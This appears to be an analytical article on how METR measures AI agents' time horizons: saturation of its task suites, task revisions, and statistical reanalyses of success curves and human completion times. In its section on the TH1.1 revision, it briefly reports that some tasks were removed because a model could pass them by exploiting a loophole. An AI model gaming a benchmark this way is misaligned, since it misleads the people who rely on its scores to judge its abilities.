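The drop comes almost entirely from the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR considers the scores legitimate because every RE-Bench task involves optimising something, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of work in general.

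The scoring probably made the jump look larger. METR converts RE-Bench's continuous scores to a pass or a fail, so a small improvement that takes a model past the pass mark raises its score from 0% to 100%. Each such pass also counts as a success on an eight-hour task, and TH1.1 has few other tasks of that length to balance it.

A handful of tasks therefore accounts for 0.7 doublings in one model's horizon. Measured on the full set of tasks, the horizon doubled every 97 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. Using the private-only figure for Opus 4.6 lengthens the doubling time to about 122 days. The long-run trend would hardly change, because most models' horizons are almost the same without the public tasks.

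This result is evidence against widespread memorisation, but it can't settle the objection in *How to game the METR plot*, because training on the subjects of the tasks would help a model with both private and public tasks.

#### Task lengths capped at eight hours

METR also refit the horizons after recording every task longer than eight hours as eight hours. Most of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have estimated times, and unusually high estimates are more likely than others to be too high. The cap shortened recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15% and affected older models less. Overestimating the long tasks therefore tilts the trend, but only slightly. A 15% cut to the horizon of Opus 4.6 would lengthen the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 97 days to about 103.

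Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so their fitted success rate on the capped tasks was above 50%. Their long horizons therefore don't depend on a few tasks with extremely high time estimates. The cap doesn't correct a two-hour task recorded as taking six, so bad estimates could still distort the horizons more than this refit shows.

### How the suite saturated

Saturation is easy to see in a benchmark that reports percentages, because scores level off just below 100%. A time horizon has no such ceiling, so it can keep rising even when a model solves nearly every task in the suite and the data no longer determine the horizon's value.

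METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon to estimate it well. For a model with a one-hour horizon, the suite has dozens of shorter tasks that the model mostly passes and dozens of longer ones that it mostly fails. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, and the longest tasks in TH1.1 take less than 30 hours. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which gives the fitted curve a steepness of about 0.59. The curve predicts success on 37% of attempts even at 30 hours, so the suite contains no task length at which Opus 4.6 fails almost every time.

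Very different horizons then fit almost equally well. The table compares the curve for Opus 4.6 with one for an imaginary model whose horizon is twice as long and whose curve is shallower:

| Task length | Horizon 12 hours, steepness 0.59 | Horizon 24 hours, steepness 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% | 89% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 74% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 62% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 54% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 48% |

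On the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, the two models would differ by only two or three passes. The total varies by about as much depending on which tasks METR happened to include. For a model with a one-hour horizon, a similar doubling would change the predicted success rate by 12 to 18 percentage points on every task between one and 16 hours, which is much easier to detect.

Very easy tasks also start to affect the result. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task of a few minutes, so when the model does fail one, the fitted curve becomes shallower. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there are no tasks to constrain it. METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only improved its performance. None of the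 other models' horizons fell substantially.

Saturation widens the confidence interval mostly upwards. Some bootstrap samples happen to leave out many of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, and in those samples almost nothing limits its estimated horizon. If a model passed every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, while the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate and more than twice as long as any task in the suite. Cotra, who works at METR, says she does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

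Saturation weakens estimates of recent growth most, because the newest model strongly influences any trend fitted to a short period. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time is 144 days using the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 and 57 days using the upper end. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described TH1.1 as nearly saturated only weeks after its release, and said that METR would need to design longer tasks to measure stronger models. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which applies to the last doubling before the suite runs out of long enough tasks.

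### TH1.1 as an experiment

When METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, it tested some of the same models on a different mix of tasks, which shows directly how much the trend depends on the mix. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had not been ready for the original paper, removed 15 tasks, and updated another 53. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time, and 13 both. Most of the removals and corrections dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks that a model could pass by exploiting a loophole. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number with a measured human time fell from six to five.

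The horizons of seven of the 14 models that METR re-estimated, in minutes, were:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

(The TH1 column has the values that METR published alongside TH1.1, and a few differ from those in the original paper.)

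These changes make the trend line steeper. Plotting the logarithms of the new horizons against those of the old ones gives a slope of about 1.26, so ten doublings on TH1 correspond to about 12.6 on TH1.1. TH1's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Dividing that by 1.26 gives 131 days, the figure METR published for TH1.1.

The tilt comes almost entirely from the two versions of GPT-4. For the five models from 2025, the same calculation gives a slope of 1.03. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, horizons doubled every 115 days on TH1 and every 113 days on TH1.1. Changing the tasks therefore affected the growth rate for 2025 as a whole much less than it affected the rate since 2023.

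Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty for AI hardly increases between two and 30 minutes, which is a likely reason the GPT-4 models' horizons moved so much. When a model's success rate barely depends on task length, a small change in the rate greatly changes the length at which it crosses 50%. Adding a few harder short tasks can then halve a horizon.

Comparisons between shorter periods within 2025 reversed when the tasks changed. On TH1, the doubling time was 204 days from o3 to GPT-5 and 102 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, so progress seemed to slow after o3 and then speed up. On TH1.1, the doubling times for the same periods were 137 and 188 days. The apparent slowdown in summer 2025 and the speed-up that followed therefore depended on METR's choice of tasks.

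METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, which could explain some of the differences. But it also ran three models on both task suites with the old software. In those runs, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at 56, and o3's rose from 94 to 116. Changing only the tasks thus shortened the doubling time between GPT-4o and o3 from 101 days to 79.

METR noted that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. But those intervals describe what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1.1 kept 155 of the original 170, so the estimates should have moved much less than the intervals allow. With this much overlap, random changes would be expected to move the doubling time since 2023 by roughly 13 to 19 days, depending on whether the updated tasks count as old or new. It moved by 34 days. Some of that may be due to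 the smaller set of models, but METR also thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no strict rule for which tasks belong in the suite, so each revision slightly changes what a horizon measures.

The revision made strong models easier to measure. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. Most of that improvement disappeared when Opus 4.6 came out within weeks of the new suite.

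### TH2 and tasks that take a week

TH2, which METR released in November 2026, adds tasks that would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best models can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of these models.

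Kinniment and colleagues estimate a combined doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. Horizons would grow about 10-fold a year at the central estimate, and about 50-fold or 5-fold at the ends of the interval. The long-run doubling time of seven months is well outside this interval, while the estimates from the two earlier suites for models since 2023 or 2024 all lie within it or close to its upper end. TH2 is therefore further evidence that growth has been faster in recent years than over the whole period since 2019, but it doesn't narrow down the recent rate.

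Few of the tasks in TH2 have formal human baselines, because collecting them takes so much human labour. People typically made about four attempts at each task in the earlier suites. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, so the 2,529 hours of human work behind the original paper would cover only about 16 such tasks. For most very long tasks, someone has to estimate how long a person would need.

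If those judgements are too high, they make the trend look steeper than it is, because only the newest models' horizons depend on such long tasks. There are 5.3 doublings between one hour and 40 hours. If a recorded 40 hours were really 20, with the error growing evenly from zero at one hour, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be about 4.4 months, which is still inside the interval. If the 40 hours were really ten, the doubling time would be about 5.8 months, which is outside it.

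Even if the human times were perfect, a problem would remain, which Nguyen and Fithian raised a month before TH2 came out. On new, longer tasks, difficulty for AIs may not rise with human time as steadily as it does over most of TH1.1. If 40-hour tasks are barely harder for AIs than 15-hour tasks, horizons will rise quickly through that range, as they may have done between two and 30 minutes. If 40-hour tasks are much harder, horizons will seem to stall. The usual logistic fit would not reveal either problem, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing plots of each task's estimated difficulty against its human time along with the horizons.

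Whether tasks are checkable or open-ended may matter more than how long they are. Developers have made much of their recent progress through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can verify the answer. Nearly all the tasks behind the horizon trend can be checked this way. Models did much worse when METR gave them work that depends on judgement, Newsroom America reports. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

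The evaluation-design task cannot yet be used to estimate a doubling time, because a model that always fails has no measurable horizon. To find out whether models are improving at judgement as fast as they are at programming, METR would need easier tasks of the same kind, on which older models sometimes succeed.

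## Reanalyses that change the success curve

Fitting a different curve to a model's passes and failures, instead of the logistic, can change the task length at which it crosses 50%. The choice of curve affects the strongest models most, because TH1.1 has few tasks long enough to challenge them. Changing the curve can therefore change the doubling time as well as individual horizons.

### Why failures on easy tasks lengthen a horizon

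A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten a strong model's curve because of how maximum likelihood scores the fit. A curve's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual results. A failure lowers the score by 0.7 if the curve gave a 50% chance of success, but by 6.9 if it gave 99.9%. A flatter curve might give the same easy task a 97% chance, and the failure would lower its score by only 3.5.

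At the best-fitting horizon, the curve's predicted successes across the whole suite must add up to the model's actual successes, with both totals weighted by task family. A curve that predicts fewer successes on short tasks must therefore predict more on long ones, so it pivots around a point in between.

For a strong model, most tasks in the suite are shorter than its 50% horizon, and the curve pivots at a success rate above 50%. The flatter curve is higher than the original for tasks longer than the pivot, which lengthens the 50% horizon, and lower for shorter tasks, which shortens the 80% horizon.

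This is why the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to nine when Alexander Barry, in his March 2026 research note for METR, credited it with every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon rose from about 70 minutes to just over two hours. These figures imply that the steepness rose from 0.59 to about 0.93, which gives the following success rates:

| Task length | Actual results | All tasks under 15 minutes passed |
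|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 80% |
| 5.5 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

The predicted success rate on 30-hour tasks drops by 12 percentage points, although Barry changed no result on a long task.

Only Opus 4.6's horizon fell substantially in this test, so failures on easy tasks can change the slope of the recent trend. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon stays at one hour, cutting Opus 4.6's to nine hours lengthens the doubling time between the two models from 97 days to 109.

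### The penalty METR removed in March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, an error in METR's software made every success curve too flat. Instead of the log-likelihood alone, the software maximised

10 × (log-likelihood) − β²

where β is the steepness. Subtracting a penalty like this is called regularisation, and statisticians use it to stop a fit from following noise in the data. Here it pulled the steepness towards zero, as if task length had little effect on success. Barry saw no good reason for that assumption. METR corrected the error by raising the factor of 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

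The penalty lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models for the same reason that failures on easy tasks do. It shortened the 50% horizons of weak models. These models fail most of the suite, so their curves pivot at a success rate below 50%. Flattening a curve lowers the part above its pivot, so these curves cross 50% at a shorter task length. Models in between pivot close to 50%, so their 50% horizons changed little. The 80% horizons were generally too short for all models, because 80% is usually above the pivot.

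METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours and 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 63 minutes. The correction changed these to just under 12 hours and about 70 minutes.

An error that lengthens strong models' horizons and shortens weak models' makes the trend too steep. Barry's note doesn't report corrected doubling times. If the correction leaves Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon unchanged, the doubling time between that model and Opus 4.6 rises from about 90 days to 97. The long-run trend changes much less, because the correction removes about 0.3 of the more than 14 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6.

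### Barry's eleven alternatives

In January 2026 METR had already said that a more flexible curve, constrained only to fall as tasks get longer, would be better than the logistic. It gave several reasons for not using one, including that the suite had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. Reproducing its results also takes about 300,000 curve fits, mostly for the confidence intervals, and a more complicated curve would slow this down.

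Barry tried eleven alternatives. Several were meant to reduce the influence of failures on easy tasks:

- **A ceiling on success.** Multiplying the logistic curve by 0.995 means it never predicts more than 99.5% success, so no failure can cost more than 5.3 points. Barry also tried a version that allows for similarity between repeated attempts at a task.
- **A curve with thicker tails.** The Cauchy curve approaches 100% much more slowly. At a point where the logistic curve predicts 99.75%, a Cauchy curve with the same horizon and scale predicts about 95%.
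- **Squared errors.** Barry fitted both the logistic and the Cauchy curve by minimising squared errors instead of maximising likelihood. The penalty for a failure can then never exceed 1, however confident the prediction was.
- **One steepness for all models.** The curve remains logistic, but a single model's unlucky failures can no longer flatten its own curve.

He also tried the Weibull curve, which comes from the study of survival times, and four methods that assume no particular formula: local regression, a spline (a smooth curve made of joined pieces), a falling sequence of fitted values, and a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length.

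For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most other models varied less. Four of the fits give these horizons, worked back from percentage changes in Barry's note:

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own steepness (METR's method) | 12 hours | 70 min |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 min |
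| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 min |
| Logistic, steepness shared by all models | 8.4 hours | 96 min |

The alternative curves mostly shortened recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, but the new estimates stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals. Part of the disagreement comes from noise in the task lengths. When Barry adjusted for that noise, all four fits in the table gave horizons between 6.8 and 7.9 hours.

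He compared the curves by cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit. For each model and task family, he refitted the curve without that model's attempts at the family and then predicted their results. Leaving out whole families matters because a curve fitted to fifteen crossword tasks would have an unfair advantage in predicting the sixteenth. The logistic curve with one shared steepness predicted best by both squared error and likelihood. METR's own method, the Weibull curve and local regression were all fairly close.

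The shared steepness probably predicts better because each model has too few results to estimate its steepness well. Predictions kept improving as Barry pulled the individual values closer to their average, until all models had the same value. This shows that the estimated differences contain more noise than information, but the models' true steepness may still differ. If all models share one steepness, the 50% and 80% horizons must have the same doubling time.

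Barry did not compute doubling times for any of the curves. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon stays at an hour, using the shared steepness lengthens the doubling time between it and Opus 4.6 from 97 days to 113. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by the full 35% would lengthen the doubling time to 117 days, but would slow growth since GPT-2 by only about 4%.

In a less formal test, a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* also found a similar overall trend after estimating horizons by local regression, which uses only tasks of similar length to judge where success falls to 50%. The confidence intervals became somewhat wider, and the commenter gave no doubling time.

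### Survival curves and high success rates

The choice of curve matters far more at success rates such as 99%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a curve with only one unknown. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person, so that success on a task of length t is

p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. Halving the failure rate doubles all of them, so the doubling time is the same at every success level.

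Ord later gave up the constant rate, after seeing Weibull curves fitted to METR's data. The Weibull formula is

p = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the scale and κ the shape. When κ is 1, this is Ord's original curve, and when κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as t increases. The fitted values were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reported in February 2026. They changed little as models improved, while the scale grew. A constant κ again gives the same doubling time at every success level, though Ord did not fit a new trend.

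The Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, with a slight advantage for the logistic. But according to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long as the logistic's. If horizons double every seven months, that gap equals two and a half years of progress. The dates at which AI could do long tasks very reliably are therefore much less certain than the doubling time.

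*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that κ can be below 1 even if the failure rate is constant within every task, so the data cannot show that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Suppose that some tasks are hard, with a high constant failure rate, and others of the same length are easy, with a low one. Failures at short lengths come mostly from the hard tasks, and nearly all the remaining successes at long lengths are on the easy ones, so the average success curve falls more and more slowly. Zhao proves that a mixture of constant rates can produce any logistic success curve with a steepness of 1 or less, which includes the curve for Opus 4.6. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

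The early steps of a task can also be harder when the task is longer. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of arithmetic steps. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. A curve fitted across tasks of different lengths therefore does not show how the risk of failure builds up within one task. This does not change the measured horizons or their doubling time, but it weakens arguments that use a failure rate per minute to predict success on tasks longer than any in the suite.

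### A shared curve with a flat stretch

In all of these formulas, success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from the data how difficulty changes with length. They used METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They chose the logistic curve with a shared steepness as their baseline because it predicted held-out results better than METR's method on 11 of 12 measures.

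Their first fit, called Model 1, replaces the logarithm of task length with a flexible function f:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each AI model has its own ability α, while β and f are the same for all of them. The function f converts human time to difficulty for AIs. It is a spline that can curve but never decrease, so longer tasks can be as hard on average as shorter ones but not easier. Barry had fitted a separate spline to each AI model, using only that model's results. The shared f is fitted to the results of all 26 models, which is probably why it beat the baseline when the separate splines did not.

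Model 2 is a full item-response model. Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, so the model gives each task its own difficulty, which combines the value of f for its length, an effect shared by its task family, and an effect specific to the task. To predict success at a given length, Nguyen and Fithian average over the range of difficulties they expect in new tasks from new families. This averaging can matter a lot at high success rates. According to Zhao, the separate Bayesian analysis in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that the 80% horizon for a typical task differs by about a factor of ten from the 80% horizon based on average success across tasks.

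The fitted f is close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A logistic curve cannot reproduce this flat stretch. In Model 2, raising the horizon from four minutes to 15 changes the predicted success rate only slightly at every task length.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the fits by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. They used four scores:

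- the log score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily;
- the Brier score, which is the squared error;
- two scores that test the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by penalising failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones.

They calculated each score with three ways of weighting the task families. Both models had better average results than the baseline on all 12 combinations. The 12 scores overlap heavily because they judge the same predictions, so this is much weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. But a spline fitted to some families predicted others better, which makes it unlikely that one unusual family created the flat stretch.

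Most of the improvement came from six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Their 50% horizons changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest AI models, the new curves were almost the same as the baseline.

Nguyen and Fithian do not calculate a doubling time, and they say they do not challenge the exponential growth. Their changes should have little effect on the trend since 2019, because the affected models are near the middle of the period and have little leverage. Trends that start in 2023 are more sensitive to such changes. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, METR's TH1.1 horizons imply a doubling every 151 days. If the first GPT-4's horizon were wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time could be anywhere from 131 to 179 days.

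### What repeated attempts add

Model 2 also allows for the similarity between repeated attempts at a task, which all agree in 83% of cases instead of the 60% expected under independence. The effective number of independent attempts is

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of attempts and r is the correlation between any two of them. The tasks near GPT-5's horizon, of which it always passed a third and always failed a third, give a rough value for r. If the remaining third were coin flips, r would be 2/3, and six attempts would be worth about 1.4 independent ones. Twelve attempts would be worth hardly any more.

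Zhao cites another sign of this dependence. Merlet Echavarría found that the task length at which an AI model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. With a steepness of 0.86, it would be about seven times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and attempts were independent.

The agreement could come from technical faults that affect several attempts made at the same time. Zhao compared attempts from the same batch with attempts from different batches and found no extra agreement within batches. The estimated excess correlation on TH1.1 was −0.04, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.09. This comparison would usually miss a small effect, but it gives no sign that such faults explain the agreement.

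Treating six attempts at a task as independent would make the standard errors near the horizon about half their correct size. METR's bootstrap avoids this mistake. METR also fits its curve to each task's success rate, so a task does not gain influence when a model attempts it more often. Dependence between attempts therefore limits how precisely METR can measure horizons but does not bias the doubling time.

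### Why ability scores reproduce METR's chart

The abilities α in Model 2 have no natural unit, so to compare them with METR's horizons, Nguyen and Fithian multiplied them by one constant and added another, choosing both to match the logarithms of the horizons as closely as possible. The result was almost identical to METR's chart, with an R² of 0.996. The rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons more closely than Model 2's own horizons did.

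In the logistic fit with a shared steepness, the logarithm of a model's horizon is its ability divided by β. Ability depends only on the model's total weighted score, so two models that attempt the same tasks and get the same score receive the same horizon, whichever tasks they passed. Model 2 also estimates ability from results on the whole suite, and the flat stretch covers only about four of the suite's 17 doublings in task length, so its ability estimates are nearly the same as the logistic fit's. The two methods differ in the last step, where Model 2 uses f to convert ability to minutes and the logistic fit assumes a straight line.

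The match supports the steady growth in METR's chart, because ability rises in nearly the same pattern without assuming that difficulty is proportional to the logarithm of human time. It cannot confirm the doubling time, because Nguyen and Fithian scaled the abilities to fit METR's horizons, so any doubling time in those horizons would have reappeared in the rescaled scores. If f is not a straight line, they suggest calling the plotted values abilities instead of time horizons. Equal steps on the chart would then be equal gains in ability, but not equal multiples of task length.

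## Reanalyses that question the human completion times

Barry's eleven curves and Nguyen and Fithian's splines all treat each task's human completion time as exact, but many of these times are rough. People typically made about four attempts at a task, and the completion time is the geometric mean of only the successful ones. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 and used an expert's estimate instead. Nobody had tried some of these tasks, and too few people, if any, had succeeded at the others.

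That makes about 66 tasks with estimated human completion times, or around 40% of the 162 that are not single-step. They include 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with roughly three in ten of those between one minute and eight hours.

Even with perfect timings, METR would have to choose how to average them and whom to time. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%, according to METR's note on the method's limitations. Timing top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would shorten the times. METR argues in the note that consistency matters more than the particular choice.

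### What failed attempts would add

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose three people would need two, four and 16 hours for a task, and the third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the two successes is two hours and 50 minutes. If the third person had finished, the mean would have been about five hours.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a study ends before every patient has recovered or died, can treat the third attempt as evidence that the task takes that person more than eight hours. METR decided against this because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Someone who misreads the instructions and submits a wrong answer after five hours has not shown that the task takes longer than five hours. Counting every failure this way could make tasks look longer than they are.

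Leaving out failed human attempts could also make the measured growth too slow. People rarely give up on a ten-minute task, but many might give up on a ten-hour one, so the recorded times of long tasks may be too short by a larger factor than those of short tasks.

In his reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Because this range is narrow, the correction can change the trend's slope only slightly. Even if the weakest model got the smallest increase and the strongest got the largest, the gap between them would grow by only 0.2 doublings, less than 2% of the roughly 13 doublings that the task lengths cover. If all of that growth fell between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the doubling time between them would drop from 97 days to about 92.

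### How noisy the lengths are

In his research note for METR, Barry measured the noise in the timings using tasks with several successful attempts, assuming that each attempt's time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor. He measured the noise in the experts' estimates using tasks that were estimated first and successfully timed later, treating the timings as the true lengths.

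He found that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of about four. In natural logarithms, the standard deviations are 0.78 for an attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. Averaging n successful attempts divides the first figure by √n, so with four successes, 80% of the averages should fall within a factor of about 1.6. An expert's estimate provides about half as much information as one timed attempt.

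The figure for estimates may be too optimistic, because Barry could check experts' estimates only on tasks that somebody had completed. Many of the estimates in use are for tasks that nobody completed or tried.

Noise this large probably makes most of the longest recorded task lengths too long. About one estimate in ten is too high by a factor of four or more, so among 20 estimated tasks that really take four hours, about two would be recorded at 16 hours or more. Other estimates are too low, but the suite has far fewer 16-hour tasks than shorter ones, so fewer long tasks can be recorded as short. The tasks recorded at 16 hours or more are therefore a mixture of long tasks and shorter ones with bad estimates. When a model passes one of the shorter ones, METR credits it with a success on a very long task.

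This reasoning assumes that experts' errors are as likely to move an estimate away from the typical length as towards it. Experts who are unsure may instead choose a length close to the typical one, in which case the highest estimates would be less exaggerated.

Noise in the human completion times also flattens the success curve. A model's failure on a 20-hour task recorded as 30 minutes counts as a failure on a short task, and its success on a 30-minute task recorded as 20 hours counts as a success on a long one. Like failures on easy tasks, this flattening lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon and shortens its 80% horizon.

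### Adding noise to estimate its effect

Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded lengths, but anyone can add more. SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", uses this to estimate what a result would have been without noise. Barry multiplied the recorded lengths by further random factors, created 200 noisier versions of the dataset for each level of added noise, and calculated the horizons again in each one. He left the single-step tasks unchanged. He then fitted the formula

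(horizon with added noise)/(measured horizon) = e^(bλ)

where λ is the variance of the added noise as a multiple of the variance already in the data, and b describes how fast the horizon grows with it. At λ = 0 the data are as METR recorded them, and at λ = 1 they have twice the original variance. Setting λ to −1 takes away the original noise, which gives a corrected horizon of e^(−b) times the measured one.

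For Opus 4.6, the corrected 50% horizon is seven hours and 38 minutes, or 36% less than the measured 12 hours. This means that by the fitted formula, doubling the variance would have lengthened the horizon by about 57%, to nearly 19 hours. Barry repeated the calculation with other curves and without the public tasks:

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | Corrected 50% horizon, all tasks | Corrected 50% horizon, private tasks |
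|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own steepness (METR's method) | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 5 h 20 min (−26%) |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 5 h 9 min (−26%) |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 5 h 13 min (−30%) |
| Logistic, steepness shared by all models | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min (−3%) |

The percentages compare each result with the same curve's uncorrected horizon on the same tasks.

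The correction for noise is small when all models share one steepness, probably because noise near the end of the suite can no longer flatten a single model's curve. Sharing the steepness had already cut the horizon to 8.4 hours. The two adjustments therefore seem to remove much the same distortion, and adding their reductions would count it twice.

Barry concluded that noise in the task lengths might account for 25–40% of Opus 4.6's horizon under METR's method, but he could not rule out any figure from zero to 60%. When he added as much noise as the data already contained, the middle 95% of the simulation results ranged from no change to a 150% increase. SIMEX also has to extrapolate a curve to where there can be no data, and the result depends on the assumed size and form of the noise. SIMEX failed with local regression because some of the noisier fits never fell to 50%. Under METR's method,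 it raised the 80% horizon instead of lowering it, by 9% on all tasks and 19% on the private ones.

The noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would slow the recent trend. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is kept at one hour, correcting Opus 4.6's horizon would lengthen the doubling time between the two models from 97 days to about 118. Reducing Opus 4.6's horizon by 60% would lengthen it to about 153 days. Growth since GPT-2 would slow by only about 5% at the central estimate.

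In their original sensitivity analysis, Kwa and colleagues found that random noise in the human completion times made little difference, which agrees with Barry's result. Errors in individual task lengths mostly cancelled in early 2025 because the best model's horizon was well inside the suite's range. They no longer mostly cancel for a model whose horizon is near the top of that range.

### The reanalysis of November 2026

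ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis, with code, on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026. Barry had corrected individual horizons, but ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the doubling time as well. The analysis covers failed attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks whose human times were roughly estimated because nobody succeeded.

With a doubling time of 207 days, the changes of less than 10% would be at most 21 days, well inside METR's own interval. Barry's correction lengthens the doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 by more than this, but it mainly affects the newest models, so it changes a comparison of two models much more than a trend line fitted to many.

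The confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. An interval that extended a factor of two in each direction would now extend a factor of about 2.2. The increase is small because errors in separate tasks partly cancel, and because the choice of tasks already causes most of the uncertainty. If the two sources are independent, errors in the human times add about 30% to the variance.

Errors that all tasks share do not average out, so ErnestScribbler's systematic error moves the horizons by as much as a factor of 2.3. Barry's figures imply a similar spread between people, since a standard deviation of 0.78 in natural logarithms is a factor of 2.2. If everyone METR hired were slower than average by that factor, a measured horizon of 12 hours would really be a little over five hours. The doubling time would stay the same because every horizon would shrink by the same factor.

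The result is good evidence that random or uniform errors in the human times cannot overturn the long-run trend. It provides less evidence about errors that grow with task length. One such error, which ErnestScribbler raises but could not test, is that METR may have timed more skilled people on harder tasks.

### Stronger people on harder tasks

A human completion time depends on who does the task. If ordinary professionals do the short tasks and exceptional ones do the long tasks, the long tasks will look shorter than they would on a consistent scale. Suppose that the people who time 15-minute tasks work at a standard speed, that those who time 16-hour tasks are twice as fast, and that the advantage grows evenly in between. The last two columns show the horizons of four hypothetical models released eight months apart, each with a true horizon equal to one of the task lengths:

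| Time at standard speed | Speed of the people timed | Recorded time | Model's true horizon | Model's measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 1.00 | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| 1 h | 1.26 | 48 min | 1 h | 48 min |
| 4 h | 1.59 | 2 h 31 min | 4 h | 2 h 31 min |
| 16 h | 2.00 | 8 h | 16 h | 8 h |

Over 24 months, the true horizon doubles six times, or once every four months, while the measured horizon doubles five times, or once every 4.8 months. Progress would therefore be faster than the chart suggests.

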